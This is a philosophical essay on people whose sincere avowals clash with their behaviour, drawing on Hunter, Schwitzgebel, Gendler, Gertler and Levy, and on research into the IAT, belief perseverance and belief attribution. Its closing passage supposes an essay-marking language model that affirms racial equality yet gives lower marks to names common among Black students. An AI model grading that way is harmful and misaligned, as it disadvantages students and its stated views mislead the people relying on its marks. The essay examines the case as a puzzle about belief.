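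Hunter's *The Nature of Believing* rejects the idea that a belief is an inner representation that causes actions. In a 2009 paper, he instead described believing something as a disposition to behave and respond in whatever ways would serve one's goals if it were true. Drucker's *Attitudes as Positions* quotes the thesis of Hunter's later book, *On Believing*, that a believer is "in a position to do, think, and feel things in light of a possibility". Neither version requires the person to endorse what she believes.

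Ouzilou (2017), in *Aliénation doxastique, contrôle et expressivité*, discusses Hunter's example of an alienated belief, which is a belief that the person who has it thinks she should not have. A mother's son has become impulsive and unpredictable, his best friend is in prison for drug dealing, and strange telephone calls come in the middle of the night. She concludes that her son takes drugs. She knows the evidence supports this, but she feels that a loving mother would not believe it of her son whatever the evidence.

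Hunter's model is Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wants to act on his desire to abstain instead. He does not regard the craving as fully his own. According to Ouzilou, Hunter thinks people can disown a belief for different kinds of reason. The mother's reasons are moral, but someone else might disown a belief because they think it goes against the evidence or that having it will do harm. Juliet could disown hers for all these reasons.

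But the mother is not a mismatch case, because she judges that her son takes drugs and objects only to her own judgement. Her example shows that people can disown a belief, but not that they can believe something they judge to be false. Another of Hunter's examples is closer to Juliet's case. He imagines that Descartes can't really believe that the truths of mathematics could have been different, even though Descartes thinks he has the best possible reasons to accept that God could have made them different.

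The difference matters for an objection from Eric Marcus, who argues in *To Believe is to Know that You Believe* that anyone who believes something can honestly assert it and can say with authority that she believes it. The mother can do both. Juliet cannot honestly assert that the races are unequal, however well she knows her own bias, and Rey's churchgoer cannot honestly assert that there is no God. If Marcus is right, neither has the belief that their behaviour suggests. But Rey and Hunter both deny that a believer must be able to honestly assert what she believes, so Marcus's argument will persuade them only if he can support that requirement without assuming that avowals reveal beliefs.

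Ouzilou thinks a person must be conscious of a belief to be alienated from it, since otherwise she could not feel any conflict with it. Juliet might therefore have the racist belief for years and become alienated from it only once she noticed the pattern in her grading. Hunter says she would then see the belief as a failure to control what she believes, and as not reflecting who she is. Ouzilou thinks describing it as a failure of control misdescribes the experience. The mother, for example, may feel disloyal because her belief followed the evidence as it should.

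Schwitzgebel sees the appeal of Hunter's view. If he had to choose, he would say that Juliet has the racist belief, since she spends little of her life reflecting on equality and her students have to deal with how she behaves the rest of the time. But he argues that Hunter's own definition does not quite support this. One of Juliet's goals is presumably to accept what is true. If the races were unequal, her sincere arguments for equality would frustrate that goal, so she is not fully disposed to act in ways that would achieve her goals if the racist belief were true. Hunter holds that someone can be alienated from a belief whether she has it fully or only partly. Schwitzgebel thinks that judging a belief false always removes part of it, so anyone alienated in that way must be somewhere between believing and not believing.

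## What psychology and ordinary usage show

Juliet, Nick and the churchgoer in Rey's example are imaginary, and philosophers stipulate how they react. Psychologists have measured how closely real people's stated beliefs match their behaviour, and how their automatic reactions change. Researchers have also asked people without philosophical training what characters believe when their sincere words and behaviour disagree.

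### Stated beliefs and behaviour

Psychologists often measure the link between a belief and a behaviour with a correlation, written r, which is 0 when neither helps to predict the other and 1 when the match is perfect. In *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence*, Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025) report an average correlation of .17 across all behaviours, .11 for health behaviours and .07 for environmental ones. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that goes with variation in belief, so .17 amounts to about 3 per cent.

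The averages come from *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024), which combined the results of many meta-analyses (statistical summaries of earlier studies). For example, believing that condoms protect against HIV correlated only .10 with using them. Changing people's beliefs also often has little effect on what they do. Experiments that successfully changed students' "growth mindset", the belief that one's abilities can improve, raised their academic performance by 4 per cent of a standard deviation (d = 0.04).

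These numbers don't show that most people are like Juliet. Someone who believes that condoms work may not have one, or may not be worried about HIV. And if nearly everyone has the belief, it can't explain why some people use condoms and others don't, so its correlation with condom use can be close to zero even if it influences everyone who has it.

Granados Samayoa and Albarracín also point out that people have to work out what a belief implies for action, and often they don't. Someone who believes "the vaccine is safe" has more to work out than someone who believes "vaccinating will protect my family". People are more likely to work this out when they are deciding what to do than when they are only gathering information. Juliet may never have asked herself what racial equality implies for the way she reads an essay. That would explain why her egalitarian view doesn't guide her grading, but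 not why her mistakes consistently favour white students.

The results can't settle which theory of belief is right, because the studies measure beliefs by asking people about them. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín deliberately avoid defining belief as a disposition to act, since that would link belief to behaviour by definition. Schwitzgebel could accept their data and conclude that survey answers are a poor guide to what people fully believe, while Gendler could conclude from the same data that people often fail to act on their beliefs.

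### The Implicit Association Test

The best-known research on people like Juliet uses the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures using two keys. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) used a standard version with seven blocks of trials.

| Block | Left key | Right key |
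|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black people | White people |
| 2 | Good words | Bad words |
| 3 and 4 | Black people or good words | White people or bad words |
| 5 | White people | Black people |
| 6 and 7 | White people or good words | Black people or bad words |

When the word "joyful" appears in block 4, Juliet should press the left key, which she also uses for Black faces. In block 7, the left key is still correct for "joyful", but she now uses it for white faces. If she associates good things more strongly with white people than with Black people, she should find block 7 easier.

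Suppose she takes 850 milliseconds on average to respond in blocks 3 and 4, and 700 in blocks 6 and 7. The usual scoring method divides the difference by the standard deviation of her response times. If the standard deviation is 300 milliseconds, her score is (850 − 700) / 300 = 0.5. (The full method scores blocks 3 and 6 separately from blocks 4 and 7, and averages the two results.) A score of 0 would mean she was equally fast with both arrangements.

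During the test, Juliet never has to say whether anything is true. This version also concerns good and bad, not intelligence, so researchers studying her supposed belief would need a stereotype version with words such as "clever" and "slow". Scores also vary from one occasion to the next, so a single score is a rough guide to any standing attitude. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2017) tested people twice, one or two months apart, and found an average correlation of only about .54 between the two sets of scores.

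### Does the test predict behaviour?

Three meta-analyses have compared scores on the Implicit Association Test with measures of how people behave and judge. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009) covered many subjects, including drug use and consumer choices. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) covered only race and ethnicity. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) included behaviour towards social groups of all kinds. Replication Index, a blog critical of the test, gives the average correlation from this last analysis.

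| Source | What it covers | Evidence | Average r for the IAT |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues | All subjects | 122 reports, 14,900 people | .27 |
| The same analysis | Behaviour between Black and white people | 32 samples | .24 |
| Oswald and colleagues | Race and ethnicity | 46 reports | .14 |
| Kurdi and colleagues | Social groups of all kinds | 217 reports, 36,071 people | .10 |

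If half of a group discriminate and half have high IAT scores, r = .14 means that about 57 per cent of the high scorers discriminate, compared with 43 per cent of the low scorers. Someone who learned only Juliet's score would have little idea how she grades.

Self-reported prejudice predicted behaviour no better than the IAT did. Its average correlation with behaviour was .12 in both the 2009 analysis of race and the 2013 analysis. When Kurdi and colleagues considered both measures together, each made a small independent contribution, .14 for the IAT and .11 for self-reports.

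In *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) argue that the first two analyses differ mainly because Oswald and colleagues counted results that nobody had expected to be positive, including 33 correlations with how people treated or judged white people, which averaged −.02. Greenwald's team applied the 2009 criteria to the later data, and the figure for race rose to .20. They add that even a small effect can do great harm if it affects many people, or the same person many times. Their critics reply in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that IAT scores still do not predict discrimination well in any of these analyses. Both sides may be right, since a bias could matter across a whole school system even if the test can't identify which teachers have it.

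The results behind these averages also vary widely between studies. In Kurdi and colleagues' analysis, results averaged .37 in studies with the most suitable methods and .02 in those with the least suitable. Most of the studies had far too few participants. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* reports later, much larger studies of white Americans' support for a Black plaintiff who had sued a company for discriminating against her natural hairstyle. Participants' scores on a race IAT and on a hair IAT each helped predict their support, even after the researchers accounted for explicit attitudes. Axt and colleagues compared the IAT with three similar measures in a study of 120,882 volunteers. The best predictor of 250 outcomes, such as support for particular policies, was a version of the IAT that covers only the stigmatised group, apparently because associations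 with the other group weaken the standard test's predictions. The volunteers reported these outcomes themselves, so the study did not test how they behave.

The results for stereotypes are the most relevant to Juliet. Oswald and colleagues found that race IATs about good and bad correlated at .17 with judgements of other people, but race IATs about stereotypes correlated at only .06. The second figure comes from ten samples, and some individual studies found stronger correlations. Jens Agerström and Dan-Olof Rooth (2011) sent applications to real employers in Sweden and later gave the hiring managers an IAT that paired obesity with poor performance at work. Managers who showed a stronger association between the two had been less likely to invite obese applicants to interview. This resembles Juliet's hiring decisions, although it concerns weight rather than race.

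Kurdi and colleagues also found that IAT scores predicted controlled and uncontrolled behaviour about equally well. This fits poorly with a simple version of the pro-judgement view, on which automatic associations produce only reactions that people can't control, while their considered beliefs guide everything else. If that were right, IAT scores should predict uncontrolled behaviour better than controlled behaviour. A defender of alief could answer that aliefs also influence deliberate choices, but alief and belief would then be harder to tell apart by their effects.

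### Are these biases beliefs?

Gertler calls the biases that the IAT measures "clearly a species of belief", because they influence unconscious processing, intentions and behaviour. The evidence that they influence behaviour is weaker than this suggests. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* points out that an IAT effect is only a difference in response times on a computer task, and may have causes unrelated to race. Influencing intentions and behaviour is also not enough to make something a belief, since fears and desires influence them too.

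Gertler's case for Nick was better, because what Nick does with salt depends on whether he wants good or bad luck. Juliet's IAT score does not show that her bias combines with her goals in this way. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* treats implicit bias as a pattern of responding shaped by a person's history, not as a hidden mental state. On that view, a high score would show one of Juliet's dispositions, not a second belief behind them.

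If the bias guides behaviour, changing it should change behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Many procedures changed scores on the IAT and similar tests, but often by less than d = 0.30, and their effects on behaviour were trivial. The changes in scores also did not explain the changes in behaviour that did occur. Most procedures were brief and took place in a single session. Lai says in Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior?* that the evidence cannot yet distinguish between the possible explanations.

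This result is weaker evidence against Gertler than it seems, because a state can be a belief and still make little difference to the particular behaviour that researchers measure. Changing a student's mindset also had almost no effect on performance, and nobody concludes that a growth mindset is not a belief. Forscher and colleagues' results therefore weaken the claim that implicit bias causes discrimination more than the claim that it is a belief.

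### Mandelbaum's argument from how biases change

In "Attitude, Inference, Association" (2016), Eric Mandelbaum argues that implicit attitudes are unconscious beliefs with a propositional structure, not associations. He says an association between two things should weaken only if the person repeatedly meets one without the other, or repeatedly meets one with something of the opposite value, so an argument should not affect it.

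Arguments sometimes change scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Pablo Briñol, Richard Petty and Michael McCaslin (2009) gave students either strong or weak arguments for hiring more African American professors. Both messages paired African Americans with something positive, but the strong arguments moved IAT scores further in African Americans' favour. An associationist could reply that strong arguments lead people to think more pleasant thoughts, which form new associations.

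That reply is harder to give to an experiment by Gawronski, Eva Walther and Hartmut Blank (2005). Participants first came to dislike a stranger and then learned whom the stranger disliked. On an indirect test, they reacted well to the people he disliked, as if they had reasoned that an enemy's enemy is a friend. If negative associations simply added up, they should have reacted especially badly to those people. But the effect disappeared when participants learned whom the stranger disliked before they came to dislike him, though the same conclusion follows in either order.

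Alex Madva (2016) objects that implicit attitudes are often insensitive to the logical form of a thought. A belief that Black people are hostile and a belief that they are not hostile have very different consequences, although both connect the same two ideas. Gawronski and colleagues (2008) trained some people to respond "no" to stereotypical pairings and others to respond "yes" to pairings that contradicted the stereotype. The "yes" training reduced the bias, but the "no" training increased it. Mandelbaum could reply that pressing a key marked "no" hundreds of times is not the same as learning that a stereotype is false. Levy's view that implicit attitudes are "patchy endorsements" falls between Mandelbaum's and Madva's.

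How long the changes last also matters. Lai and colleagues (2016) tested nine procedures on 6,321 students at 18 American universities. All nine reduced racial bias on the IAT immediately, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later. If an argument had changed what the students believed, we would expect at least some of the change to last. Mandelbaum could explain this by saying that a mind stores many related beliefs and the procedures changed only a few, but an associationist could say the same about associations.

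The research supports Mandelbaum's claim that automatic reactions can respond to information as well as to repetition, but it doesn't establish that Juliet has a stable belief that Black people are less intelligent. Many of the clearest results involve strangers whom participants learned about only in the laboratory, whereas Juliet has had her reactions to race for most of her life.

### The "Obama effect"

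Schwitzgebel cites a 2009 study by Ashby Plant and colleagues as evidence that such long-standing reactions can change. They reported a large fall in anti-Black bias on the IAT among people who had seen a lot of Barack Obama during his presidential campaign.

Kathleen Schmidt and Brian Nosek (2010) then examined the scores of 479,405 people who had taken the race IAT online over two and a half years, before, during and after the campaign. They found very little change. Their volunteers were not a random sample of Americans, and different people took the test each day, so some individuals could have changed. But a large, widespread effect should have appeared in so much data.

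Scores have since changed slowly. Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji (2019) analysed 4.4 million tests from 2007 to 2016 and found that racial bias had fallen by about 17 per cent and bias about sexual orientation by about a third. Schwitzgebel can still say that Juliet's reactions would eventually change if she met enough brilliant Black people, but the Obama campaign is poor evidence for this. The slow decline is also compatible with Gendler's view that aliefs change the way habits do.

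### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Gendler's view requires genuine beliefs to change as soon as the evidence does. Research on belief perseverance, the tendency to keep a belief after losing the grounds for it, suggests that many don't. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told some students they had done very well and others they had done badly, then admitted to having made up the results in advance. Students told they had done well still rated their ability higher than those told they had done badly.

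Gertler uses belief perseverance to argue that Nick's superstition is a belief. She also takes an example from Eric Funkhouser, in which a young American Christian realises that he would have been an equally sincere Muslim if he had grown up in Iran. He sees that this is a reason to doubt his belief that only Christianity leads to paradise, but he keeps the belief.

The students say they are good at the task and the Christian professes his faith, so their words match what they believe. Neither example is a mismatch case like that of Nick, who denies that spilled salt brings bad luck. Belief perseverance therefore shows that people can keep a belief after losing the evidence for it, but not that they can keep one they judge to be false.

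The students may also have thought they still had evidence. A woman who is told that she is good at spotting real notes may explain this by how well she understands her friends, and the explanation still seems sound after she learns that the result was false. Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) found that false beliefs about firefighters persisted more strongly in people who had written an explanation of them. Nick, by contrast, can't think of any good reason to fear spilled salt.

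### Giving reasons for love

Explaining an attitude can also change it. Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft (1993) repeatedly asked students to analyse why their romantic relationships were going as they were. The reasons that came to mind may not have been the real causes of the students' feelings, as in Gertler's example of Lucy. Their reported feelings about their partners then moved towards whatever those reasons suggested, so someone who could think of mostly complaints would become less positive.

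In earlier research by Wilson and colleagues (1984), couples who had analysed their reasons gave answers that predicted less accurately whether they would still be together months later. This suggests that they had not discovered what they felt all along. If deeper reflection always brought avowals closer to a person's standing attitude, the couples' answers should have become better predictors.

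Defenders of the pro-judgement view can accept this by saying that the students changed their minds, perhaps only briefly. It is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks an avowal reveals what a person believed before being asked. But both experiments measured feelings, and Gertler's extension to Lucy's belief that she will marry Schroeder is plausible but untested. Juliet also differs from the students, because she has reflected on racial equality many times and always reached the same conclusion.

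### What ordinary people say about belief

Philosophers often support an account of belief by appealing to what we would naturally say. Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested what people do say in "Knowing That P Without Believing That P" (2013). In one of their stories, Kate has studied hard for a history exam but panics when asked what year Queen Elizabeth died. She writes "1603", which is right, though she feels she is only guessing. Of the participants asked whether Kate knew the answer, 87 per cent said yes, compared with only 37 per cent of those asked whether she believed it.

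The other stories featured an absent-minded driver, a professor with a prejudice she rejects, a frightened filmgoer and a self-deceived husband. In each case, people were more willing to say that the character knew the relevant fact than that the character believed it. This is surprising, since most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it. It also suggests that many people withhold the word "believes" from someone whose reactions don't fit the belief. But participants could answer only yes or no, so their disagreement does not show that any of them regarded the character as in between believing and not believing.

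David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer (2013) replied that the word "believe" had made participants think of what was going through Kate's mind during the exam. When the question made clear that a belief could be information she still had but couldn't bring to mind, most people said she believed the answer. Their result favours the representationalist's distinction between storing a belief and having access to it in Kate's case, but it helps less with the prejudiced professor, who can easily bring her considered view to mind.

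Other studies found that people give great weight to speech. Rose, Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri (2014) told participants about patients with Capgras delusion, who say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them but often don't act as though this were true. Participants judged that the patients believed their delusions, which many philosophers doubt, and were influenced more by what a patient repeatedly said than by what he did. If people judged Juliet in the same way, they would say that she believes in racial equality.

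Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015) suggest that people use "belief" in two ways. Someone has a *thin* belief if she takes a claim to be true and stores it as information. A *thick* belief also involves a further commitment, such as endorsing the claim emotionally, being pleased that it is true, or promoting it. In a scenario from research by Dylan Murray, Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood (2013), a student has grown up believing that the sun goes round the Earth but gives the textbook answer in a physics exam. Many people say that she knows the Earth goes round the sun but does not believe it. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri take these people to mean that she lacks the thick belief. When Buckwalter and colleagues worded the question to cover only thin belief, people were much more willing to say that she had it.

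The distinction does not settle what Juliet believes. She has the thin belief that the races are equal, and much of the thick one too, since she argues for equality and racist remarks shock her. She falls short in how she perceives and judges individual people, which neither definition focuses on. Rey's churchgoer might lack the thin belief that God exists but have the thick one, because he values and promotes it.

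Neil Van Leeuwen, Kara Weisman and Tanya Luhrmann (2021) asked people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu to complete sentences with a word for either "think" or "believe". In all five countries, people were more likely to choose "believe" for religious claims than for everyday facts. Juliet may therefore answer differently when asked whether she "believes" in equality than when asked whether she "thinks" Black students are as clever as white ones.

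Several studies using different stories have found the main result, that people sometimes attribute knowledge but deny belief, so it is not peculiar to Kate's case. More generally, Florian Cova and colleagues repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy and obtained the original result in roughly 70 per cent of them. But the studies of belief attribution used short written stories, often with English-speaking participants, and small changes in wording had large effects.

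### What the results rule out

These findings show that nobody can tell what a person believes from a single IAT score. They also show that beliefs can persist after the evidence for them disappears, unless the students' opinions about their own abilities were not beliefs. Automatic reactions can respond to information as well as to repetition, so a defender of alief needs another way to distinguish aliefs from beliefs. And because people's use of "believes" varies with the question, ordinary usage can't show that either speech or conduct is the single correct test of belief.

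An experiment on how bias combines with people's goals would do more to decide between the accounts than further IAT data of the same kind, since every account can accept that someone may sincerely avow equality and still show bias. People who avow racial equality could be asked to choose a teammate for a quiz, and later an opponent they hoped to beat. If they merely felt uncomfortable with Black players, they should avoid them both times, but if they took Black players to be less clever, they should avoid them as teammates and choose them as opponents. The second result would show that the bias works with people's desires much as a belief does, which would favour Gertler over Gendler. Schwitzgebel could still reply that someone who sincerely rejects the idea that Black players are less clever has only part of the belief.

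## What each account implies for judging people

A theory of belief matters outside philosophy when someone has to decide whether to rely on a person, criticise him or help him change. In Tumulty's example, Frances, who forgot Harry's birthday, is the partner of Colin, the father who avoids the laundry. She faces all of these decisions about him.

### Colin's share of the work

Colin enthusiastically helped plan an equal division of housework and child care, and he still praises it. But he struggles to make himself do unpleasant jobs, especially those associated with women that nobody outside the family will see. He is also slower than Frances to notice what needs doing. He never meant his talk as posturing, and he would be horrified if someone pointed all this out.

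Colin's desires might explain much of what he does, even if he believes that he and Frances should share the work equally. If he dislikes dull work and enjoys admiration, he may happily push a pram through the park and leave the ironing. So the evidence that he believes otherwise is weaker than in Juliet's case. But suppose his behaviour also suggests that he regards the work as mainly Frances's. The three accounts then have the following implications for how to judge him.

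| Question | He is in between | He has two beliefs | His behaviour shows his belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is "I believe we should share the work equally" true? | Neither true nor false | True, but he also believes the work is mainly Frances's | False |
| What will he do? | Praise the arrangement and leave most of the dull work to Frances | The same, with each belief guiding him in some situations | The same, and he will avoid finding out how little he does |
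| What should a friend tell Frances? | Which jobs he does and which he leaves | Which belief guides him at home | That he doesn't really believe in sharing |
| What is he to blame for? | Falling short of what he professes | Having a sexist belief alongside a better one | Having a sexist belief and hiding it from himself |
| What would count as improvement? | Gaining the habits, attention and feelings he lacks | Losing the sexist belief | Admitting the sexist belief and then losing it |

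The last column follows Rey, who explains such avowals by self-deception. Hunter's alienated believer fits Colin less well because Colin doesn't yet know about the pattern. He also has a motive for not knowing, since he enjoys both his free time and his reputation.

### Which differences are real?

Suppose Frances is considering a job with long hours and asks a friend whether Colin would keep the house running. The useful answer is that he will take the children to the park and let the laundry pile up, whatever the friend thinks about belief. Saying "He believes in sharing" would mislead her even if it were true. The accounts differ here only in wording. Their disagreement about whether his avowal is true is also mostly about wording, because it depends largely on how much a person must do to count as believing something.

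The accounts can make different predictions. Suppose Frances suggests that she and Colin each write down every job they do for a fortnight. If Colin is deceiving himself, he will probably put this off or argue about what counts as a job. If he has two beliefs that he never brings together, he may readily agree and still leave the dishes. If he has only failed to form the right habits, keeping the list might be enough to change him. The in-between account is compatible with all of these outcomes, which makes it harder to refute but also less useful to Frances.

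The accounts also support different criticisms. Tumulty distinguishes criticising someone for doing the wrong thing from criticising him for doing the right thing badly or incompletely. If Colin is in between, Frances can say that he is bad at equal parenting without accusing him of thinking that housework is women's work. On the other two accounts, her criticism includes that accusation, and on Rey's she is also accusing him of hiding the belief from himself.

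A rota might give Colin better habits, but if he is deceiving himself, it could also help him avoid asking why he needed one. Ending the mismatch between his words and behaviour would not be enough, because he could do that by announcing that the housework is Frances's job, which would be more candid but no fairer to her. In other cases, people should change what they say rather than what they do. Schwitzgebel imagines Kennedy, who sincerely says that money hardly matters above a basic income but whose choices and feelings suggest otherwise. Her stated view may be naive, and Schwitzgebel would be glad if she felt free to act against it.

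### Two uses of belief attribution

Schwitzgebel argues that attributing a belief to someone normally has two roles. The "testimonial" role is to report what the person would say and defend, and the "predictive-explanatory" role is to predict and explain what she does. If a student believes class starts at 2 pm, she will say so when asked, and she will try to be there at 2 if she wants to attend. People therefore rarely need to decide which role they have in mind.

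When someone's sincere words and behaviour disagree, people judging what he believes have to decide which to go by. A radio producer looking for a father to argue for equal parenting could ask whether Colin believes in it, and "yes" would be a good answer. If Frances asked the same question to find out who will cook on Thursday, "yes" would be a bad answer.

People usually speak about their own beliefs in the testimonial way, but not always. Schwitzgebel imagines Daniel, the graduate student who condescends to low-paid workers, at age sixty. After years of disappointing jobs under horrid bosses, Daniel has lost his awe of the elite. He says that at thirty he didn't believe deep down that the working poor deserved equal respect, and that now he does. He would have given the same opinion at both ages, so he must be talking about something other than his opinion.

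Schwitzgebel thinks people simplify when they assume that one thing fills both roles. The two-belief account seems to provide a belief for each role, but the match is imperfect. Colin's egalitarian view may lead him to vote for longer paternity leave, and his contrary view may show in his speech when he says he "helps" Frances.

### Answering for an attitude one rejects

On the view Smith (2012) defends in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Colin would be answerable for any sexist attitude he has, even if he says it is not really his because he rejects it. Smith argues that people are answerable for whatever reflects their judgements about what counts as a reason, because it makes sense to ask them to justify it. It makes no sense to ask someone to justify his height, but people are answerable for most of their attitudes, and often for what they fail to notice or do, which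 would include the dishes Colin overlooks.

Someone can be answerable for two attitudes that conflict. Smith's example is a man who fears spiders but sincerely says they aren't dangerous, though she exempts genuine phobias. An egalitarian may find herself treating a person's race as a reason not to hire him. Others can still ask her to justify this, because her sincere words don't settle what she treats as a reason. But being answerable doesn't make someone guilty. Colin deserves moral criticism only if what he does violates a moral norm.

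David Shoemaker objects that some attitudes reflect on a person without resting on any judgement. A mother may still care about her son, a serial killer, even though she judges him worthless, and it would be pointless to ask for her reasons. Smith replies that her care probably rests on reasons, such as their shared history, since a mother who gave up her son at birth would presumably not feel it. Smith admits that she sees no way to settle the disagreement. The disagreement matters for Colin, who may leave the ironing simply from habit, because his own mother always did it. If so, his conduct might reflect no judgement for him to defend.

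### Levy's patchy attitudes

Levy is much more willing to excuse people for the effects of implicit attitudes. In *Am I A Racist?*, he uses several experiments to support his view that these attitudes are "patchy endorsements", something between associations and beliefs. People will pay extra for a sweater that a celebrity has worn, but not as much extra if it has been washed since. Association alone doesn't explain this, because people have pleasant associations with clean laundry. But people also prefer a drink sweetened from a jar labelled as sugar to one from a jar labelled "not poison", apparently because some mental process doesn't register the "not". In another experiment, people learned that one group behaved well and another badly, and then that the researchers had mixed up the groups. Their stated opinions reversed, but their implicit attitudes did not.

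In *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, Levy considers theories on which people are responsible only for what they control. Control doesn't require awareness. A great tennis player adjusts to the surface and her opponent without thinking about it, but she is in control because she responds systematically to what matters. Suppose an employer's implicit bias leads him to choose a man over a better-qualified woman. The choice is sexist because he failed to respond properly to her qualifications. Levy concludes that, because of this same failure, the employer lacks the control he would need to be responsible for the sexism.

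Levy says his argument would fail if Mandelbaum were right that implicit attitudes are structured beliefs. So whether someone is to blame can depend on whether he has a second belief or only a patchy attitude.

Stammers (2017), in *A Patchier Picture Still*, denies that there is a clear boundary between beliefs and implicit attitudes. For patchy attitudes to be a separate kind, every belief would have to respond to evidence more broadly than any implicit attitude does, with a clear gap between them. Stammers argues that some ordinary beliefs are less responsive than some implicit attitudes. In one study, participants saw strangers' faces paired with character traits and learned that some of the descriptions were the opposite of the truth. Their automatic reactions depended on which descriptions were true, not just on how pleasant the words were. If Stammers is right, we can't excuse someone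 just because their attitude is implicit. We would have to ask how well that attitude responds to reasons.

Colin's attitude seems to respond quite well to reasons, though not to good ones. He works harder when other people can see him, so he can evidently do the work. Levy's excuse better fits Colin's slowness to notice jobs, but even there the excuse would not last, because Levy's argument concerns only direct responsibility. As Levy explains in the comments on *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, people who discover a bias may acquire a duty to do something about it, and they can be responsible if they don't. Some orchestras, for instance, guard against bias by having musicians audition behind a screen. Smith and Levy might therefore disagree about whether to blame Colin for what he has failed to notice so far, but both could blame him if he saw Frances's list and changed nothing.

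Zheng, in *Three Studies That No Moral Philosopher Should Ignore*, recommends that we set aside whether a biased action expresses the person's agency and ask what burdens and duties to assign. Frances can follow this advice without a theory of belief. She can ask Colin to take over the laundry, including noticing when it needs doing.

### A lie, a mistake or a commitment?

Colin is sincere, so his avowal is not a lie. Whether he is mistaken depends partly on what he says. "We should share the work equally" is a claim about fairness, and it can be true whatever he believes. "I believe we should share it equally" is a claim about himself, and it is false only on the behaviour-first account. If he adds "I don't think of it as Frances's job", that is false on both the behaviour-first and two-belief accounts. On the in-between account, neither claim about himself is quite right or quite wrong.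 All three accounts therefore allow that he can misjudge his own attitudes, even though he knows what he would say in an argument.

The philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes avowing a belief from attributing it to oneself on the basis of evidence. Nick does the latter when he infers from his dread that he is superstitious. Colin avows a belief when he asks himself whether equal sharing is right and, by answering that it is, commits himself to that answer.

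In Elizabeth Anscombe's example, someone who says "I'm going to bed at midnight" tells others what to expect but also states an intention. If he is still up at one, his forecast was wrong and he has also failed to act on his stated intention. Similarly, Colin's avowal gives Frances grounds to complain that he isn't living up to what he said, whereas a failed prediction would only give her a reason to expect less of him.

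Tumulty notes that Moran allows us to ascribe a belief to someone who could not avow it, though only "under a certain tension". Moran rejects the idea, which Schwitzgebel accepts, that avowal is just one way among others of showing a belief. Moran's view explains why Colin could not finish his task just by discovering the facts about himself. Even if Frances's list convinced him that he treats the work as hers, he would still have to decide whether it is hers.

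But people can make a commitment and still fail to act on it. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who has sincerely resolved to stop but finds at the gaming table that his resolution does not stop him. The gambler could evade the problem by treating his weakness as a fixed fact about himself, or by ignoring his record and declaring a fresh start. Colin could do the same by saying that he just isn't someone who notices mess, or by repeating how much he believes in sharing.

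### Is the dispute only verbal?

Suppose three philosophers agree about everything Colin says, does and feels, and about what causes it. One says that he is in between, another that he has two beliefs, and the third that he believes the work is Frances's. They could all describe him in the same way if they avoided the word "belief" and any substitute for it. They would expect the same behaviour from him and give Frances the same advice. They seem to disagree only about how to use the word "belief".

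Schwitzgebel accepts part of this. He calls such cases "antecedently open", meaning that the facts allow more than one reasonable classification. But he denies that this makes the choice trivial. People who agree about every detail of an interrogation can still disagree about whether to call it torture, and much may depend on the answer.

The argument also assumes that the philosophers agree about the causes, but in practice they disagree about whether someone like Colin has a second attitude that works as a belief does, and about whether a motive keeps him from recognising it. Such an attitude or motive would affect what he does when Frances proposes the list and, if Levy is right, how much he is to blame.

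Even if Frances and Colin agreed about the causes, they could disagree about how much credit Colin deserves for his good opinions, and they could do so without using the word "belief". The Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming held that anyone who really knows how to treat his parents treats them that way. He thought people who claim to know what is right but have trouble doing it are asking for a kind of moral half-credit, and he refused to give it. Schwitzgebel is more lenient and suggests that sincere judgements may be worth half or a quarter of the credit, especially if the person feels guilty about falling short.

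## Applying the three accounts to language models

A large language model is a network trained to predict text. It takes a passage and gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Developers first train the network on a vast amount of human writing, which is called pretraining, and then adjust it in post-training to answer as a helpful assistant. Its weights, the numbers set during training, usually stay fixed while people use it, but its activations, the temporary patterns inside the network, change with every token.

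Suppose a university uses a model to mark essays. When asked whether black students are as clever as white students, the model says they are and gives good reasons. But it gives the same essay a lower mark when the name at the top is more common among black students. This looks like Juliet's case, but it is less clear what counts as an avowal and whose avowal it is.

### Avowal, sincerity and behaviour

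Everything the marking system does is output, either text for a reader or tool calls, which are instructions that another program carries out, for example by entering a mark in a database. Words and deeds therefore differ mainly in how they relate to the proposition about race and intelligence. A direct answer to a question about it is the nearest thing to an avowal. The marks are behaviour because the truth of the proposition is relevant to them, although nobody has asked about it.

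In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think text can count as action. Much human action now takes place in text, and they think someone who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires. Some models also control robots, or write and test software over many steps.

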